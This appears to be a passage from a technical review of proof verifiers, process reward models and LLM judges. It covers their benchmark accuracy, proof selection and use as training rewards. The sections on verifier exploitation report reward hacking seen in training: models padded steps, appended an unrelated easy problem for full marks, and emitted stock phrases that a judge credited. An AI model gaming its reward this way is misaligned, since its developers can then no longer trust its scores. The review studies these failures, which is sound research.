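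DeepSeek-R1 came out in the same month as the PRM and led it by only 8 points when asked directly. The PRM's percentages suggest that the test used 100 solutions, so each of these differences has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points. DeepSeek-R1's 8-point lead could therefore be chance, though its 15-point lead with step labels is less likely to be. GPT-5's lead is far outside the margin with either method.

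A PRM's age therefore matters a great deal. One built today from a newer model might close much of the gap, but we can't tell from the table how much.

Size matters less in this comparison, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has less than half the PRM's parameters and still scored 10 to 13 points higher. But the PRMs scored higher than ordinary chat models of the same size and generation.

The judges also had more computing time. Pandit and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their highest setting, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer, while a PRM reads the solution once. Limiting computing time would shrink the judges' lead, since they do worse when they reason less. Whether the extra time makes the comparison unfair depends on how the verifier will be used. Long answers are practical for checking one important proof, but may not be for scoring millions of steps in training.

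The comparison between the LeanPRM verifier and commercial judges is similarly unequal. The verifier was trained to answer within 6,656 tokens. The Claude models could use 16,000, or 32,000 on a second attempt if the first answer was cut off. Unreadable answers lowered the verifier's score on Hard2Verify by only about two points, so if the tighter limit hurt the verifier at all, it probably did so mainly by shortening its reasoning.

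### Thresholds and published solutions

Pandit and colleagues tuned the PRMs' thresholds on Hard2Verify itself, but they gave each PRM a single threshold that balanced its scores on all three tasks. A threshold tuned only for finding the first error might raise a PRM's score on that task, but probably by much less than the 32-point lead.

Judges may also have seen the problems and their official solutions in training. That is unlikely to help a strong judge much more than being given the solutions does, and when Dekoninck and colleagues gave them to GPT-5, its accuracy barely changed (89.3% without them, 89.0% with them).

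Many of the Hard2Verify problems were also new. Pandit and colleagues date 35 of the 80 to July 2025, a month before GPT-5's release. Some of these are older, because they come from the 2024 shortlist, which includes the problems used at that year's IMO. For example, shortlist problem A1, where Seed-OSS-36B accepted an incomplete list of cases, was the first problem of the 2024 contest.

The risk is greater for judges released in 2026, because Hard2Verify has been available since October 2025 and their training data may have included its proofs, and possibly the labels. Qwen3-4B, the model behind the LeanPRM verifier, is older than the benchmark and can't have been trained on it. Any such exposure would exaggerate the judges' lead of 8 to 13 points over that verifier. The experiment with official solutions doesn't rule this out, because a judge that has memorized the label can give it without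 checking the proof.

### Which results survive

GPT-5's lead over the 2025 PRMs is too large for any of these problems to explain, and several of them, such as the vague prompt, probably made it smaller. But those PRMs are older and use much less computation than GPT-5, so the lead doesn't show that general judges beat the best PRM one could build today. On proofs, it is also uncertain whether the judges of early 2025 were much better than the PRMs of the time.

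Comparing the two verifiers trained from Qwen3-4B avoids most of these problems, because they have the same age, size, instructions and response limit, and neither needs a threshold. The one trained on LeanPRM still beat the one trained on PRM800K by more than nine points on both Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. LeanPRM's stricter labels may have helped, since they are closer to the way people grade proofs, but that would still be a reason to train a proof verifier on proofs.

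## Evidence from use: choosing among proofs and rewarding a model in training

The LeanPRM verifier's nine-point lead over the PRM800K verifier on proof benchmarks shrinks to under three points when they are used to choose among proofs of the same problem. Training is a riskier use, because a model can learn to raise its verifier's scores without getting better at solving problems. Most of the evidence on training comes from problems with final answers or from outside mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about proofs.

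### Picking one proof out of sixteen

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested proof selection on IMO-GradingBench. They drew 16 graded proofs of a problem and had the verifier judge each one. They then picked at random from the proofs it accepted, or from all 16 if it accepted none.

| Who picks | Picks that graders had marked correct |
|---|---|
| Verifier trained on LeanPRM | 35.9% |
| Verifier trained on PRM800K | 33.2% |
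| Random choice | 32.4% |

The PRM800K verifier hardly beat chance because it is lenient. It accepts about 13 of 16 proofs (79%), and the choice among those is random. Its acceptance rates imply that about 34% of the proofs it accepts are correct, which is close to the observed result.

The LeanPRM verifier's gain is also small. It beat random choice by 3.5 points, or one more correct pick in about 30 problems. Its advantage stopped growing at eight candidates, probably because a pool that size nearly always contained an accepted proof, and adding candidates doesn't make the accepted proofs any better.

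This is less than its benchmark score suggests. If every problem had the same share of correct proofs and the verifier were equally accurate on all of them, a balanced accuracy of 66.4 would give at least 39% correct picks. Real problems differ, and a verifier can't help much when nearly all the proofs of a problem are correct or nearly all are flawed. Part of the benchmark score may also come from accepting more proofs of easy problems, which doesn't help the verifier choose between two proofs of the same problem.

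Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report no selection results for the commercial judges, so this test doesn't show how much better a frontier judge would choose.

### Judging proofs one at a time or in pairs

A judge can also choose by comparing proofs directly. Mahdavi and colleagues tested the two approaches against each other because earlier studies disagreed. Dekoninck and colleagues had found that a tournament of comparisons worked better, while the ProofBench paper had reported the opposite.

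In single-proof judging, the judge gave 32 verdicts on each proof, and the method selected the proof with the highest average. In the tournament, the judge compared every pair of proofs, and the method selected the proof with the most wins. For 16 proofs, single-proof judging takes $16 \times 32 = 512$ calls and the tournament takes $\tfrac{16 \times 15}{2} = 120$. The judges were two general models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B.

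Which method did better depended on the judge and on the collection of proofs. One of the two collections had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the score by 3.4 points, and only 14 had a correct proof to find. Adding a reference solution or marking scheme did not help either method, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them.

A judge can become more accurate at grading proofs without getting better at choosing among them. When Mahdavi and colleagues had a judge write several verdicts on a proof and then choose the most convincing one, F1 on contest proofs rose from 63.1 to 68.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 37.2 to 46.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same method did not improve selection, because it had mainly made the judges stricter, and a stricter cutoff doesn't change which proof ranks highest.

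They also averaged the scores of different judges, but the averages generally did not beat the best single judge. The exception was an average that included an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained on the Open Proof Corpus. The test proofs came from the same corpus, so the verifier's training on similar proofs may explain why it helped.

Comparing all pairs becomes too expensive with hundreds of candidates, so Mahdavi and colleagues combined the methods. A knockout tournament first reduces $n_p$ proofs to $n_s$ finalists, and the judge then gives $n_j$ verdicts on each finalist. Every knockout comparison eliminates one proof, so the number of calls is

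$$(n_p - n_s) + n_s\,n_j .$$

With 256 proofs, 16 finalists and 32 verdicts per finalist, this takes 752 calls. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640.

On problems with final answers, the combination beat majority voting and did at least as well as a knockout alone. The evidence on proofs is much more limited. It comes from one problem, problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chosen because GPT-OSS-120B can barely solve it. The combination picked a correct proof half the time, and a simpler baseline never did.

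Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 48 proofs of Problems 5 and 6 from the same contest. The weaker GPT-OSS-120B wrote all of them, and all had critical errors, so there was no correct proof to choose. GPT-5 rejected 41 and accepted 7. Its verdicts were correct for 85% of the proofs, but every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts solved this.

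### Older PRMs choosing among gradings

Ospanov and colleagues used PRMs to choose among gradings. A general model graded each of their 48 olympiad solutions 16 times, and a PRM picked which of the 16 gradings to keep. They tried two early PRMs, one from Math-Shepherd and one from the RLHFlow project. The table gives agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| How the final grade was chosen | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B |
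|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading, no selection | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Most common of 16 grades | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM picks | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| RLHFlow PRM picks | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The PRMs beat the majority vote in only two of eight comparisons, and one of those wins was by 0.01. On a second set of solutions, in which a language model had planted errors, neither PRM beat the vote for any of the three graders tested.

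This is only an indirect test of proof checking. The PRMs scored a grader's written assessment, which looks very different from the solutions they were trained on. The graders had a reference solution and a marking scheme, so a good assessment depended partly on applying the scheme. Both PRMs are old and weak, and the sample is small. A modern verifier reading the proofs themselves might do much better.

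### How a model exploits its verifier

When a verifier is used to choose among proofs, its mistakes affect only the proofs it scores, but in training the model changes its solutions in response to those scores, so a rare mistake can become common.

Developers often sample a group of solutions to each problem and compare their rewards. If solution $i$ gets reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal is

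$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes solutions like $i$ more likely. Suppose all 16 solutions in a group are wrong, but the verifier accepts one. That solution gets a signal of about 3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, so the update strongly reinforces whatever misled the verifier. If the verifier accepts all 16, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

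In a very simple example from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace every digit in a string according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the end of the answer. A response with earlier mistakes but a correct ending earns as much as a fully correct one, so the reward does not discourage those mistakes.

### What models did with rewards for steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed such exploitation in mathematics. They trained 14-billion-parameter generative PRMs on labels from a general model, Qwen3-32B, which checked each solution 16 times. A vote across those checks determined the label for each step. They then used the PRMs to provide rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems with final answers.

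In one version, each correct step earned $1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. Each step in a correct ten-step solution therefore earned 0.1, while the only step in a correct one-step solution earned 1. Training compared the rewards of individual steps across all the solutions in a group, so the single step scored far higher, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The PRM usually marked the beginning of that block as correct, so the model still received the full reward.

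Another version caused the opposite behaviour. If the PRM accepts $k$ of $n$ steps and $y$ is its overall verdict (1 or 0), the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y .$$

Here a model can dilute its mistakes with trivial steps. A rejected solution with three bad steps earns 0.34 if it has 19 steps in total and 0.37 if it has 39. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, with simple additions spread over several lines.

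The worst failure occurred when the researchers rewarded only the overall verdict, not individual steps, and left the format free. The model attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks. Two of the PRMs were awarding perfect scores within 50 to 100 updates, while the model's accuracy on real tests fell to almost zero.

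Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that rule, a model rewarded for the overall verdict averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers. A PRM can therefore be a useful reward despite its mistakes, at least on problems of this kind.

The PRM that gave this result had not scored highest on ProcessBench:

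| PRM | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | Accuracy of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gives step verdicts only | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Explains each verdict | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The model trained with the second PRM did better on all six benchmarks, so a small lead in finding errors does not reliably predict which verifier will work better as a reward.

Known answers also let the researchers notice when training had gone wrong. With proofs, a rising reward could mean that the model was writing better proofs or that it was getting better at exploiting the verifier, and someone would have to grade the proofs to find out. DeepSeekMath-V2 is so far the best evidence that rewards from a verifier can train a model to write proofs, since human experts graded the finished system's proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave the use of their verifier as a reward to future work.

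### Lenient verifiers do more damage than noisy ones

The weak judges and the PRM800K verifier mostly err by accepting flawed proofs. An experiment outside mathematics suggests that this kind of error is harmful in a training reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. A flawed verifier supplied the reward, but the researchers could still measure the true quality of every explanation, because a program can compute exactly which features of the request determine the decision.

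Before this training, the explanations scored 0.731 on the exact measure. Training with the exact reward raised the score to 0.871. Training with a lenient verifier, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, lowered it to 0.667, although the explanations scored 0.940 on the lenient measure. The model had learned to cite nearly everything, and one explanation listed eight features when three settled the decision.

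A verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because the model's decisions were soon always right. Every explanation then earned full reward, so 137 of 150 updates gave the model nothing to learn from. Random mistakes by the verifier mainly weakened the learning. The lenient verifier did harm in every repeat run, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

By analogy, a proof-writing model rewarded by a lenient verifier might learn to state hard claims confidently without proving them. Nobody has measured this with the verifiers discussed here.

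Stronger general judges are harder to exploit, but models can still exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges used to reward models for answering medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score partway through training and then got worse, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. But the panel continued to reject some of the points that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited.

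*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors in training, describes two cases in which a verifier's weaknesses hurt training. In one, a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. In the other, an LLM judge gave credit for certain stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:".

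### What a check costs

Small dedicated verifiers are attractive because they are cheap to run. The LeanPRM verifier also works within a lower token limit than the Claude models, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't give prices, so the saving is unknown.

Mahdavi and colleagues counted the tokens their judges generated per check. The table gives the average count and the F1 of a majority verdict over five checks. Every check used the same prompt.

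| Judge | Tokens, contest proofs | F1 | Tokens, ProofBench | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 6,327 | 37.2 | 6,150 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on proofs | 5,271 | 68.8 | 4,644 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 16,807 | 63.1 | 12,650 | 76.0 |

The trained verifier wrote about a third as much as GPT-OSS-120B. It scored higher than that model on the contest proofs but lower on ProofBench, so it was a reasonable trade-off. Training also shortened its checks.

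At the ProofBench lengths, judging 16 proofs 32 times each takes about 6.5 million tokens per problem with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.4 million with the trained verifier.

Training needs even more verdicts. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 256 problems per update, so each update needed 4,096 verdicts. At the prices Grayzel paid to grade olympiad proofs, one update would cost about \$665 with Claude Opus 4.7 and \$6.50 with GPT-OSS-120B. Several hundred updates with Opus would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cost is therefore a strong reason to avoid a frontier judge as a training reward, but a much weaker reason to prefer a dedicated verifier over a cheap general judge.
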